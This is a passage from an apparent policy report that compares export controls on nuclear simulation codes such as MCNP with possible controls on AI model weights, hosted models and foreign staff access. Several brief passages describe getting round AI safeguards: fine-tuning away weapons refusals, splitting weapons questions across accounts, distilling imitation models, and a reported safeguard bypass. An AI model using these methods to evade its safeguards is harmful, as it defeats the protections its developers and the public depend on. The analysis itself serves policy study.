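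Los Alamos has had less success with its plan to publish Whisper, a program that helps analysts set safety limits from MCNP's results. The laboratory's technology transfer office raised concerns about an open-source license for a program that RSICC had already distributed alongside MCNP. So far, that earlier distribution has mattered more than the program's capabilities. The Nuclear Criticality Safety Program reported in late 2025 that there had been no news since fiscal 2023.

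The government can also tighten control over a program after thousands of people have it. Since 2010, RSICC has distributed over 12,000 copies of SCALE, an Oak Ridge suite of programs for reactor and safety calculations. According to RSICC, the Energy Department placed all versions of SCALE under Part 810 in February 2023, although Valentine's slides from December 2024 still describe the decision as pending. RSICC knows who ordered the earlier copies, so it can at least tell them that the rules have changed.

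### Access to a code and access to a model

Each way of using MCNP has a rough equivalent in AI:

| Access to MCNP | What the user can do | AI equivalent | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Read, change and compile the solver | Training code and training data | Train the model again, with enough computing power |
| Executable | Run the solver on any input | Downloadable weights | Run the model privately and train it further |
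| Closed server | Submit input decks that RSICC keeps | Hosted service | Send prompts that the provider can keep |
| Variant of the code | Same as with the original, plus the changes | Fine-tuned model | Same as with the original, plus the new training |

The comparison in the second row is the least accurate. A user with an MCNP executable can get the results of its methods but has no practical way to change them. Weights are much easier to change, as the one-weight model of the shielding problem shows. Suppose someone downloads the trained model, with w at 0.5, and wants it to work for another material that absorbs neutrons at a rate of 0.6 per centimeter. They measure how many neutrons get through a slab 2 cm thick, which gives an exponent of 1.2, and apply the same training rule as before. The weight moves from 0.5 to 0.58, then to 0.596 and 0.5992. They don't need the first developer's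 measurement or training program.

The saving is far greater for a language model. Its developer trains it on trillions of words, while someone adding a specialty may need only a few thousand examples and a rented computer. Further training can also make a model stop refusing to answer questions about weapons. For a user who wants to modify a model, downloadable weights are therefore more like MCNP's source code than its executable.

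The source code comparison is also imperfect, because training a model takes far more computing than compiling a program. Anyone with MCNP's source code can easily compile it on an ordinary computer, so RSICC's rules make sense for MCNP. A person with a frontier developer's training code and data would still need months on thousands of specialized chips to produce the weights. If the government applied the same rules to AI, and approved requests for weights more readily than requests for training code, it would release the finished and most expensive part under the lighter procedure.

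The closed server and a hosted AI service are much more alike. In both cases users get answers without holding the file, and the operator can keep records, close accounts or install a correction for everybody at once. An AI company could also let customers fine-tune a model on the company's computers, check their training examples and keep the resulting weights. RSICC's server has no such option because it holds only executables.

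Some of the server's safeguards would be weaker for a chatbot, though. RSICC can allow plain text because its solver reads the text only as a description of a physical problem, whereas people usually use plain text to get around a language model's restrictions. Reviewers would also learn less from the records, because someone asking about weapons can spread the subject over many innocent-looking questions, use several accounts, or invent a harmless reason for asking.

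Keeping the file on the server does not protect everything in it, because a user of either system could collect the answers and train an imitation on them. An imitation of MCNP would cover only the kind of problem the user had simulated, such as neutrons passing through slabs. A hosted language model answers questions on almost any subject, so its imitation could be much broader.

If RSICC's rule on variants were applied to AI, every model fine-tuned from controlled weights would itself be controlled. That rule would be harder to apply than to state. A hospital that trained such a model to summarize patient records would need approval to share it with another hospital, even though the new training had nothing to do with weapons. If a developer used low-rank adaptation and published only the small file of changes, officials would have to decide whether that file counts as a variant. The Whisper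 case suggests that such decisions can take years.

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so an investigator with both files could tell that one came from the other. A model trained to imitate another by learning from its answers might share no weights with the original, like the two models in the earlier example that had different weights but the same absorption figure. A rule based on copying would not cover the imitation, and a rule based on what the model can do would require testing it.

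Old copies are the hardest to control. RSICC has a name, an employer and a stated purpose for every copy of MCNP it has sent out, but it still relies on users to destroy their copies when they leave. Developers of open-weight models generally let people download the weights without checking who they are, and those people can upload the files elsewhere. If the Energy Department decided to control such a model's weights after release, as it did with SCALE, it would have no list of people to notify.

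## Which export rules cover nuclear software and model weights

RSICC can refuse to send someone MCNP because the code falls under Part 810, the Energy Department's rule on nuclear technology. Other software falls under two broader sets of rules. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and other defense articles. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and most things that no other agency controls.

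The rules that apply determine which officials review a request and whether publishing a program frees it from control. The government has changed its position on model weights several times since January 2025.

### Four questions in order

A lawyer normally asks whether an item is classified, then whether it is a defense article, then whether it is nuclear technology, and turns last to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which exclude items that another agency controls exclusively. Classification comes first because an export license cannot replace declassification. For example, an authorization under 10 CFR Part 810 never permits anyone to transfer classified information.

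| Question | Agency | Route to permission | Maximum penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it contain classified nuclear information? | Energy Department | No export license; sharing requires an agreement between governments | Life in prison for passing on Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States |
| Is it on the Munitions List (ITAR)? | State Department | License before export | 20 years and $1 million; civil fine of about $1.27 million or twice the value of the deal |
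| Is it technology for producing special nuclear material (Part 810)? | Energy Department, through the NNSA | General authorization for listed destinations, specific authorization otherwise | 10 years, or life with intent to injure the United States or aid a foreign nation; civil fine of $127,973 |
| Do the EAR restrict the item, its destination or its use? | Commerce Department | License, unless an exception applies | 20 years and $1 million; civil fine of about $374,000 or twice the value of the deal |

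The civil fines are the 2025 figures, which probably still apply because the government issued no inflation adjustment for 2026, according to a notice from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Part 810 fine is the smallest per violation, but each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. A company that wrongly gave a foreign engineer access to a controlled code for 30 days could owe up to 30 × $127,973, or about $3.8 million.

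Category XVI of the Munitions List covers articles related to nuclear weapons. The entry relevant to software covers tools that simulate the environment a nuclear detonation creates, or the effects of that environment on equipment, structures or people. A typical example is a program that predicts whether a satellite's electronics would survive a nearby nuclear explosion.

Weapon design codes are usually classified, so a lawyer working out which rules apply can usually stop after asking whether the code is classified. Scarlett (2023), in *Export Control Overview*, a training talk for Los Alamos staff, places the laboratory's weapon design work under a separate NNSA policy, NAP 476.1, which is based on the Atomic Energy Act. The policy sorts information into three tiers, and only the first is classified. The laboratory's ITAR items are mostly things such as high explosives, armored vehicles,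 drones and satellites.

Data can fall under ITAR even if the program that reads them does not. In 2017 Los Alamos recorded a violation because an employee had included equation-of-state data in a publication on high explosives. The data came from an export-controlled database, and some belonged to the Defense Department, which had not given its approval. The owner of a code may therefore need one agency's permission to share the solver and another's to share the data library.

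### What Part 810 covers

Part 810 applies to anyone under US jurisdiction who takes part, directly or indirectly, in producing plutonium, enriched uranium or other special nuclear material abroad. The listed activities include enriching uranium, making fuel, reprocessing spent fuel and developing nuclear reactors, since any reactor that runs on uranium makes some plutonium. The list does not include designing weapons.

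The rule covers software because its definition of "technical data" includes "computer codes that can directly or indirectly affect the production of special nuclear material". The word "indirectly" makes the definition very broad. MCNP can calculate the chain reaction in a reactor core, so the Energy Department controls its export, even when a hospital physicist wants it to design a radiation shielding wall.

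Appendix A to the rule lists the destinations that the Secretary of Energy has generally authorized. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) counted 51 in June 2026, after it added Thailand. An American company can send most reactor technology to these destinations without applying for approval first. It must report the activity within 30 days of starting, and its agreement with the recipient must require the department's approval before the technology goes to an unlisted country.

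Work on enrichment, reprocessing, fuel that contains plutonium, heavy water or reactors built to produce plutonium is too sensitive for general authorization and needs a specific authorization for every foreign country, including France and Britain.

To get a specific authorization, a company must describe the technology, its approximate value, the recipient and the project. The Secretary of Energy decides whether the activity would be "inimical to the interest of the United States", with the agreement of the State Department and after consulting the Commerce and Defense Departments and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Secretary weighs ten factors, including whether the country accepts international inspections, how much the technology would add to its existing capabilities, and whether it could get something comparable elsewhere. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Assistance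 to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2025), small businesses' requests often involve computer codes, and these businesses told the department that a first application took up to 40 hours of legal help.

The Energy Department's list is based only on nuclear risk, so another agency can still be suspicious of a country on it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the EAR. In November 2026 its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) imposed license requirements on advanced AI chips going to five countries where BIS saw a high risk of diversion. Two of the five, Singapore and Thailand, had joined the Energy Department's list since September 2025. If an AI model counted as nuclear technology, a company in Singapore might be able to receive it without advance approval but need a license for the chips to run it.

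### How the codes divide, and how some have moved

RSICC's customers sign its *Software Export Control Agreement*, which specifies the export regime for each group of codes. The 2016 version puts MCNP, its derivatives and RELAP under Part 810 and the rest under the EAR. Valentine added SOCKEYE to the Part 810 group in his 2023 slides.

| Code | What it does | Regime |
|---|---|---|
| MCNP and its variants | Tracks particles through matter | Part 810 |
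| RELAP | Simulates coolant in a reactor, including during accidents | Part 810 |
| SOCKEYE | Simulates heat pipes, sealed tubes that cool some small reactors | Part 810 |
| SCALE | Calculates reactor physics and the risk of accidental chain reactions | Part 810 since February 2023, according to RSICC |
| Other RSICC packages | Various | Generally the EAR |
| MCNPTools | Processes MCNP's output | Outside all three, as open-source software |

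In practice, responsibilities are less clearly divided between the Energy and Commerce Departments than in the table. The 2016 agreement also describes an Energy Department policy of reviewing requests for every RSICC code, including those under the EAR, if the person or destination is not on the Appendix A list. Codes can still be exported after review. RSICC sent 146 packages to China over roughly the decade to 2023, compared with 1,746 to Canada.

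SCALE is the clearest example of uncertain jurisdiction. One of Valentine's June 2023 slides lists it with MCNP as a Part 810 code, but the next slide, on the codes that the NNSA regulates, omits it. Since even the distribution center's director was inconsistent, a professor with a copy on a laboratory computer was unlikely to know which rules applied.

Users can ask the NNSA's nonproliferation office for advice, and it normally replies within 30 days. But only a written interpretation from the Energy Department's general counsel binds the department.

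The department has also amended the rule to settle an unclear case. In March 2000, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2000) made explicit that Part 810 covers the production of special nuclear material with particle accelerators as well as reactors. The department could describe the change as a clarification because the Atomic Energy Act already covered production abroad in general terms. It could try the same approach with AI.

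### Published software

All three regimes exempt published information, but on different terms. Under the EAR, unclassified technology or software counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further, and posting it on an open website is enough. Part 810 exempts information that is "generally accessible, without restriction, to the public", along with the results of fundamental research. ITAR is stricter. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Export Control Overview*, a general release to the public counts as publication only if the responsible government agency has approved it first, so a company cannot exempt defense data from ITAR just by posting them online.

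Tens of thousands of copies of MCNP have been distributed, but the code has not been published in this sense because its license forbids users to pass it on. If Los Alamos obtained the necessary approvals and released the code on an open website, Part 810 would stop applying to it. The laboratory has already released other programs this way.

Several programs that do similar work to MCNP are openly available. One is OpenMC, a Monte Carlo code started at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that simulates neutrons in reactors. Anyone can download its source code, so if RSICC refuses to give MCNP to an engineer in China, the engineer can simulate a reactor core with OpenMC instead. The best argument for keeping the control is that MCNP's users have compared it with experiments for decades, so its errors are better known. That advantage shrinks as people test the open codes against the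 same published experiments.

Part 810 can restrict help with using software even when the software itself is public, because it covers "assistance", which includes instruction, training, working knowledge and consulting. Los Alamos treats MCNP training for foreign nationals as a Part 810 activity. Handing over a textbook or a copy of OpenMC is a transfer of public information, but an American who spent a month using both to improve a reactor design for a company in an unlisted country would probably need a specific authorization. A language model can also help a company use such materials to improve a reactor design.

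### The 2025 control on closed weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security published the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and added model weights to the Commerce Control List as entry 4E091. According to the text quoted on JD Supra, the entry covered the parameters of an AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. At 10^15 useful operations a second per chip, 10,000 chips would take 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to reach the threshold.

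The entry covered only closed weights, which the developer keeps private, and only for models trained with more operations than a set threshold. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, closed models above the threshold were still exempt if they were less powerful than the best open-weight model. The control could therefore loosen without any decision by the US government. If a foreign developer released a stronger open model, every closed American model less powerful than it would become exempt.

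According to King & Spalding, the rule also applied to weights trained abroad on advanced chips made with American technology or equipment. In the *AI Diffusion Rule*, the Bureau of Industry and Security separately warned cloud companies about customers who rented computers to train models above the threshold and whose headquarters or parent company was in certain countries.

Part 810 covers software based on what it can help someone do, while 4E091 covered model weights based on how much arithmetic went into training the model. Under 4E091, a small model trained to design reactor fuel would have been far below the threshold, but a very large model that was no help with nuclear physics would have needed a license. Counting operations is easier because a developer knows the number before training ends, whereas finding out what a model can do takes months of testing, and people may disagree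 about the results.

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the main provisions of the AI Diffusion Rule. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff to ignore it. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* attributes the instruction to Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS.

The announcement did not repeal the AI Diffusion Rule. A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect. GAO also found that the blanket refusal to enforce it was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised companies with covered weights to keep checking their transactions, because the government has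 five years to bring a case over an export violation. BIS removed the AI Diffusion Rule, including entry 4E091, on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). By then the control on closed weights had been in the regulations for 22 months without ever being enforced.

### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

While that entry was dormant, the Commerce Department controlled two models by letter. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license to export its Mythos and Fable models or to give any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the reported concern was that researchers had found a way around the safeguards and could use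 the models to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not block only foreign persons at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

On June 26 Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos. Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models after a new evaluation of diversion risks, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks, according to DW. Meanwhile, one of its customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, had sued to overturn the directive.

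The letter relied on two powers. One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown raises two doubts about using these powers for an AI model. The first is that the EAR define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not name one. The second is that the letter treated access over the internet as an export, although BIS had taken the opposite view in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014.

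The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes the older view that no export takes place when foreigners remotely use software on a company's American server, as long as they cannot download it and receive no code, license key or controlled technology. The Energy Department has been more cautious with the radiation transport code MCNP, and people from unlisted countries need approval even to use the closed server at Oak Ridge. Unless the law or BIS's reading of it changes, a hosted AI model can reach foreign users much more easily than a hosted transport code.

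### What applies to weights in late 2026

As of late 2026, the Commerce Control List has no entry for model weights. The November rule that removed the entry, 4E091, controls computing power instead. Exporters now need a license for advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to supply large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. This makes it harder for those companies to train or run large models of their own. The rule does not restrict American developers from sending their weights abroad.

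Closed weights probably remain subject to the EAR as ordinary unlisted items. Exporters can send such items to most destinations without a license, but they need one for embargoed countries, for blacklisted buyers, and whenever they know the item will help to make nuclear explosives. The department can also send another letter. Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly alternative, in which BIS would describe the models that concern it and place them in 0Y521, a holding category for items the control list does not yet cover. Developers would then know the criteria in advance, whereas Anthropic did not in June.

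Open weights are in a stronger legal position because the exemption for published software and technology does not depend on the list. Some developers attach conditions to their open models, such as a ban on military use. The EAR's test concerns restrictions on redistribution, so a ban on certain uses would probably not affect the exemption, but a license that forbade redistribution would.

### Nuclear assistance from weights with no secrets in them

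The nuclear rules might cover model weights directly. If a model trained only on public, unclassified text can help an engineer design a reactor or a fuel reprocessing plant, Part 810, read literally, could cover its weights, because they are computer data that can "indirectly affect" the production of plutonium.

The Energy Department controls MCNP because the program turns knowledge into results, even though the equations it solves are in textbooks and most of its cross sections are on public websites. An AI model does something similar when it applies textbook physics to a particular design. MCNP is therefore a good answer to a developer who argues that everything the model learned was already public.

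The developer's better argument is that "technology" in Part 810, as in the EAR, covers only technical data *required* for a listed activity. Los Alamos wrote MCNP to simulate nuclear particles. A general language model can translate poetry as well as explain reactor physics, and nobody needs it to build a reactor. The Department of Energy would have to read "required" very broadly to control a model that a billion people might use for other things.

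How strong each argument is depends on the model and on how people get it:

| Case | Would Part 810 apply? |
|---|---|
| A reactor company fine-tunes a model on its own unpublished designs and sends the weights abroad | Almost certainly, as with the designs themselves |
| A developer installs a general closed model on a customer's computers in an unlisted country | Arguable; "indirectly affect" favors control and "required" weighs against it |
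| A foreign engineer gets detailed help with a reactor from a hosted chatbot | Possibly, as "assistance", even though the weights never leave the United States |
| Anyone can download the weights | Probably not, because they are publicly available |

The third case would be hard to administer. A human consultant knows who the client is and can apply for an authorization before starting work, but a chatbot may help thousands of strangers with reactor questions in a day, most of them students, and the company seldom knows their citizenship. Only criminal penalties require a willful violation, although the department must consider how culpable the violator was when it imposes a civil fine. A company that the NNSA had warned about a particular user would face much greater legal risk than one that only ran a popular service.

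Part 810 could have the odd result of restricting private weights more than published ones. A developer that kept its weights private and watched for misuse might need authorizations for some foreign customers. If it published the same weights, the exclusion for public information would probably remove them from Part 810 altogether, but the developer would lose any chance of stopping a misuser.

Part 810's list of activities does not include weapon design, so the rule might not cover a model that could explain bombs but not fuel production. The regulation mentions nuclear explosives mainly to limit its authorizations, none of which cover help that the provider knows, or has reason to know, is for a nuclear explosive. For information about weapon design, the first question would be whether it is Restricted Data.

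ITAR would apply most easily to a narrow model. A surrogate trained to predict how a nuclear explosion damages electronics does the same job as the simulation tools in Category XVI, and the State Department could treat it as one even if every training example was unclassified. ITAR fits a general model poorly, because its definition of technical data excludes public domain information and the general science taught in schools and universities. If the State Department found controlled technical data in a model's weights, the developer could not avoid the controls by publishing them, because ITAR requires government approval before a public release.

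Neither department seems to have published an interpretation of how these rules apply to model weights. A developer unsure whether the rules cover its model can ask the Energy Department's general counsel for a binding interpretation.

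## Access by foreign nationals and allied governments

The controls that the Commerce Department placed on two Anthropic models in June 2026 covered the company's foreign employees in the United States as well as its customers abroad. They covered those employees under the deemed export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national as an export to that person's home country, even if it happens in an American office. The weapons laboratories have worked with this rule for decades, but it applies only to unclassified material. A foreigner can see a classified weapons code only through an agreement between governments.

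### One researcher and three requests

Suppose a French physicist takes a postdoctoral position at Los Alamos. She wants to read MCNP's source code, run the executable, and attend a class on using it. She stays in New Mexico the whole time, and no files leave the laboratory.

MCNP falls under Part 810, which covers executables and teaching as well as technology and source code. If it fell under the Commerce Department's EAR, only some of these requests would matter. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's overview defines a deemed export under the EAR as a release of technology or source code, which can happen through a demonstration, a conversation or a site visit. The definition does not include executables, which give a user results without revealing the method.

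| Request | A code under the EAR | MCNP, under Part 810 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the source code | Deemed export; needs a license if the rules require one for her country | Export; the NNSA must approve it |
| Run the executable at the laboratory | Not a deemed export | Export, but usually routine because France is on the list in Appendix A |
| Attend a class | Deemed export if the teacher reveals unpublished technology | Export; the laboratory may have to ask the NNSA |

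Under ITAR, teaching a foreign person how to design or develop a defense article is an export, even if the teaching is only spoken.

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *MCNP Online Class Registration* (2021) has applicants list every citizenship they hold, their employer and their job background. People from outside the laboratory must also give the date of their license from RSICC, the distribution center, so they cannot use the class to bypass it. Staff then enter the date they sent the request to NA-242, an NNSA office, and the date the export was approved or denied. A separate box for people who need only a check against a list of denied persons suggests that some forms never go to the NNSA. The division responsible for MCNP also has a line for approving or refusing the export.

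According to Scarlett, the physicist needs approval from the laboratory's Export Control Team before she sees any export-controlled information in her daily work. The request goes through the system that tracks foreign visitors. The Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), an order that took effect in March, requires each request to specify the information or technology, the place, the reason and the dates. Only US citizens may approve a request. Approval lasts up to four years, or two if the subject is sensitive or the person comes from a country on the department's sensitive list.

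Export law treats a foreign national with a green card as a US person, so she needs no export approval, but the laboratory must still record her as a foreign national and list the access in her work plan. The rules also differ between agencies for someone who was born in Iran, kept that citizenship and later became French. The Export Administration Regulations treat her as French because they use her most recent citizenship or permanent residence, while the Energy Department's order applies the rules for Iran because it uses whichever of her countries faces the most restrictions.

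### What the auditors found

In practice, much depends on the host, the employee who invites and supervises a foreign researcher. Auditors have repeatedly found that hosts and laboratories did not follow the rules.

GAO's *DOE's Foreign Visitor Program Has Major Weaknesses* (1988) reported that the department and its weapons laboratories had failed to obtain the required background data on most foreign visitors and had done a poor job of identifying which subjects were sensitive. GAO visited three laboratories in the 1990s and presented its findings to Congress in *Department of Energy* (1998). Two of the three did few background checks on visitors from countries the department considered sensitive. Some visitors with suspected links to foreign intelligence services got in without the laboratories knowing of those links. GAO concluded that the problems it had found in 1988 essentially persisted.

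In 1999 the DOE Office of Inspector General, the Energy Department's internal watchdog, examined deemed exports and found that the laboratories generally relied on hosts to notice whether a foreign researcher's assignment raised an export question. Several hosts did not know about the licensing requirement or did not understand it, and the department's guidance was unclear about when a license was necessary. After a further inspection, the office recommended in March 2000 that the department spell out what hosts must do. The office reported that the department still had not done so by April 2004.

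The 2004 inspection also found that General Atomics, a private company, fully considered deemed exports when it assigned staff to projects involving sensitive equipment. Ames, a department laboratory in Iowa, did not consider what foreigners could learn by looking at such equipment, although the DOE Office of Inspector General had explained in 2000 that visual inspection counts as a release. Access to a code is easier to overlook than access to a machine, since a colleague can read the code over someone's shoulder or open it from a shared folder. In the late 2000s, Lobsenz reported in *Defense Daily* that counterintelligence officials at one laboratory feared foreign researchers could download data from its internal network.

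These audits mostly assessed whether laboratories followed procedures. A missing background check does not show that a visitor took anything. A clean record is also weak evidence of security, because a laboratory that never asks whether a code is controlled will have no violations on record.

A more recent inspection dealt with publication. Published material is exempt from export controls, and one mistaken approval releases it to every country at once. After a hotline complaint, inspectors examined three papers from Los Alamos and one from Livermore. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Allegation Regarding National Nuclear Security Administration Laboratories Not Following Export Control Regulations* (2025) did not substantiate the complaint. Los Alamos had found ITAR information in its three papers and had obtained approval from a Pentagon office that reviews publications. But NNSA officials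 doubted that this office had the authority to interpret ITAR. They preferred the State Department's review but said they could only advise the laboratories to use it.

Los Alamos sent the Pentagon office 94 of its 12,263 journal articles in 2024, and Livermore sent 96 of 1,202 publications. The tenfold difference in rates may be partly due to how each laboratory counts. Inspectors chose the four papers because of the complaint, so their finding is weak evidence about the others. The NNSA agreed to help the two sites ask the State Department for an official opinion by the end of 2025.

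Penalties for letting foreign staff see controlled technology have been light. GAO reported in 2011 that the Commerce Department had fined 14 US companies a total of about $2.3 million for this over six fiscal years, an average of about $164,000 per company. Commerce had also suspended the export privileges of three violators.

### The ban on citizens of four countries

In December 2024 Congress moved from screening individuals to excluding people by nationality. The House had proposed barring Chinese and Russian citizens from the weapons laboratories in its version of the annual defense bill. The Biden administration objected that a screening process already existed, according to ExchangeMonitor's *White House says proposed NDAA restriction on nuclear site visitors* (2024). *US Lawmakers Aim to Limit Citizens of China and Russia* (Ambrose, 2024) reported that June that the Senate Intelligence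 Committee wanted to extend the ban to all Energy Department laboratories.

The final law added Iran and North Korea but covered only sites that serve the weapons and naval reactor programs. Since April 15, 2025, citizens and agents of the four countries may not enter non-public areas at Los Alamos, Livermore, Sandia, the weapons production plants or certain naval reactor sites. U.S. permanent residents are exempt. The Energy Department may partition a facility that does both weapons work and basic research, such as Livermore's fusion laser (Ambrose 2024, *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries*).

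The energy secretary can waive the ban for an individual under its current text, *10 U.S.C. § 6222*. The secretary must certify to Congress at least 30 days ahead that the visit serves national security and that the visitor will see no classified information or Restricted Data. The department must also have completed a background review that found no previously unreported ties to a hostile military or intelligence service.

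The law bans admitting people to a place but does not mention computer access. In *Communication to the LANSCE User Community*, a notice to scientists who use its neutron source, Los Alamos National Laboratory nevertheless said it would rescind both physical and cyber access for citizens of the four countries. Cyber access matters more for a code, because a researcher can run it from anywhere.

Citizens of the same four countries can still work at the department's other laboratories, subject to more checks. If they want access to a technology listed as restricted in the department's Science and Technology Risk Matrix, an under secretary normally has to approve the request after counterintelligence officers have vetted them. People who come to use a shared research facility, such as an x-ray source, are exempt from that step.

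*DOE National Labs Describe Impacts from Trump Orders* (Zhang, 2025) reports that shortly before the ban, Los Alamos had about 100 people from the four countries and Livermore had about 60 Chinese citizens without permanent residence. Across the laboratory system in fiscal 2025, the department counted roughly 1,900 short visits by Chinese nationals, 1,300 long research assignments and 2,100 jobs, according to a letter from Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee. The senators also asked whether any of these people could use export-controlled technology (IANS, *Chinese access to US labs draws Senate scrutiny*, 2026).

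Senator Tom Cotton and others want to extend the ban. In January 2026 eleven senators urged the energy secretary to act, arguing that Chinese researchers at the laboratories had compromised American AI innovation (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Senators to Wright*, 2026). The GATE Act would apply the ban to all 17 laboratories, add Cuba to the list, and allow waivers with notice to Congress within 30 days (Kredo, *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs*, 2026).

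### The cost in talent

The main objection to restricting foreign nationals' access is that the laboratories lose good scientists. The directors of Los Alamos and Livermore told a House committee in February 2025 that they were coming into compliance, and others have made most of the public argument about talent. Geraldine Richmond, who oversaw science at the Department of Energy under President Biden, told senators that month that American research "would not function without foreign-born scientists and engineers". She said 60% of doctoral-level computer scientists and mathematicians in the United States were born abroad. At the same hearing, Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico pointed out that Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, who helped build the first atomic bombs, came from countries then at war with the United States.

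Paul Dabbar, Richmond's predecessor, wanted to extend the ban to every laboratory. In the record of that hearing, *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, 2025), he argues that refusal should be the default, with exceptions, because officials had delegated approvals to too low a level.

For weapons codes, the ban probably adds little protection. Even before it took effect, foreign nationals could not see classified codes as ordinary employees. Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, told the House committee that past espionage at his laboratory had generally involved classified information, so the people responsible mostly had authorized access. Wen Ho Lee, who copied the weapons files described earlier, was a US citizen. The ban does protect the unclassified side of laboratory work, including export-controlled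 codes, internal networks and conversations at lunch.

The ban does modest harm at the weapons laboratories, where it affected fewer than 200 people, although the laboratories also lose those who might eventually have become citizens, obtained clearances and worked as weapon scientists. Extending the ban to all 17 laboratories would affect thousands of people, many of whom work on subjects such as particle physics, where there is no controlled code to protect.

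### The 1958 agreement with Britain

Under the Department of Energy's August 2026 order on nuclear weapon data, foreigners may receive such data only under agreements for cooperation, and only as sections 123, 141 and 144 of the Atomic Energy Act allow. No visa, license or waiver would let a French physicist see a classified design code. Section 141 forbids sharing Restricted Data with other countries outside such agreements. Section 123 sets out how the government makes an agreement, including approval by the president and review by Congress. Section 144 lists what the government may share.

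Congress amended section 144 in 1958 to let the United States exchange weapon design information with allies that had already made substantial progress in developing nuclear weapons. Britain, which had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957, qualified. The condition excludes most American allies and limits the damage to nonproliferation, since the recipient already knows how to build a weapon and the exchange mainly improves its designs.

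The United States and Britain signed the Mutual Defense Agreement in July 1958, and it still governs their cooperation. It lets them exchange classified information on the design, development and manufacture of nuclear weapons, which is broad enough to include codes. Los Alamos works with Britain's weapons laboratory, the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), and the British Ministry of Defence through joint working groups (JOWOGs) and separate technical exchanges. A special NNSA policy covers these, and a UK program office at Los Alamos arranges physical shipments. The ordinary order on foreign visitors does not apply to visits under the agreement. When Mason told Congress that classified information is denied to all foreign nationals, he presumably was not counting this exchange.

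Neither government seems to publish a list of the codes shared across the Atlantic, or to say whether the laboratories exchange source code, executables or only results. The 1990s ruling that classified almost every description of a design code may be one reason.

The laboratories could find errors by exchanging only results, without showing each other their source code. Suppose each calculates the slab problem with a million particles, and one gets 13.5% and the other 13.9%. The results differ by about 3%, while chance would normally produce a difference of about 0.35%, so at least one laboratory has an error in its solver, data library or input deck. Since neither country now tests weapons, an independent code is one of the few remaining checks on a calculation.

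A British physicist in a working group takes part on behalf of the British government, which has agreed to protect what she learns. Only her own promise and her employer's supervision protect what the French physicist at Los Alamos learns. An AI company could not rely on the British arrangement by hiring British engineers, because the agreement is between governments and does not give every British citizen access.

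### Which jobs on a weapons-trained model count as access

AI developers employ people from many countries and usually give engineers broad access to models in development. For a model trained on weapons data, a developer would have to review staff access task by task. The table compares weights trained on Restricted Data with weights trained on unclassified but export-controlled data, such as reactor designs and MCNP source code. Access to the first kind would require a clearance and a need to know, while access to the second would depend on each person's citizenship. Nobody has published rules for weights, so the entries are inferences from how the government treats codes.

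| Task | Trained on Restricted Data | Trained on Part 810 data |
|---|---|---|
| Write training software and test it on public text | Not access | Not an export |
| Select, clean or read the training data | Access | Export |
| Store, copy or administer the weights | Access | Probably an export |
| Read training logs and sample answers | Access, until a classifier clears them | Export if they show controlled data |
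| Send prompts and read the answers | Access | Probably an export |

Writing the software is the easiest task to share because it doesn't require access to secret data. A foreign engineer can build and test the whole training program on public text, and cleared colleagues can then run it on the secret data. Universities can similarly develop methods for weapons codes on unclassified problems.

RSICC's license rule for cluster administrators, if applied to model weights, would cover the people who maintain storage, backups and the software that serves the model to users. At a large company, that could be hundreds of people in several countries.

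Logs would cause trouble more often. When a training run fails, engineers look at error messages, graphs of the model's progress and samples of its writing. On a classified system, all of these are unreviewed output. An error message may contain part of the document the program was reading when it crashed. A foreign specialist who could fix the fault in ten minutes would have to wait for a classification reviewer to check the message, and the laboratory might prefer to give the problem to a less experienced engineer with a clearance.

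Sending prompts to a language model resembles running an executable, which the EAR would let a foreign employee do in an American office. But a physics code only returns numbers for a problem the user has described, while a language model can explain a method in words. If it explains an unpublished method to a foreign employee, the answer itself may be a release of technology, even if the employee knows nothing about the weights. A company could therefore let foreign staff use such a model only if it controlled the model's answers.

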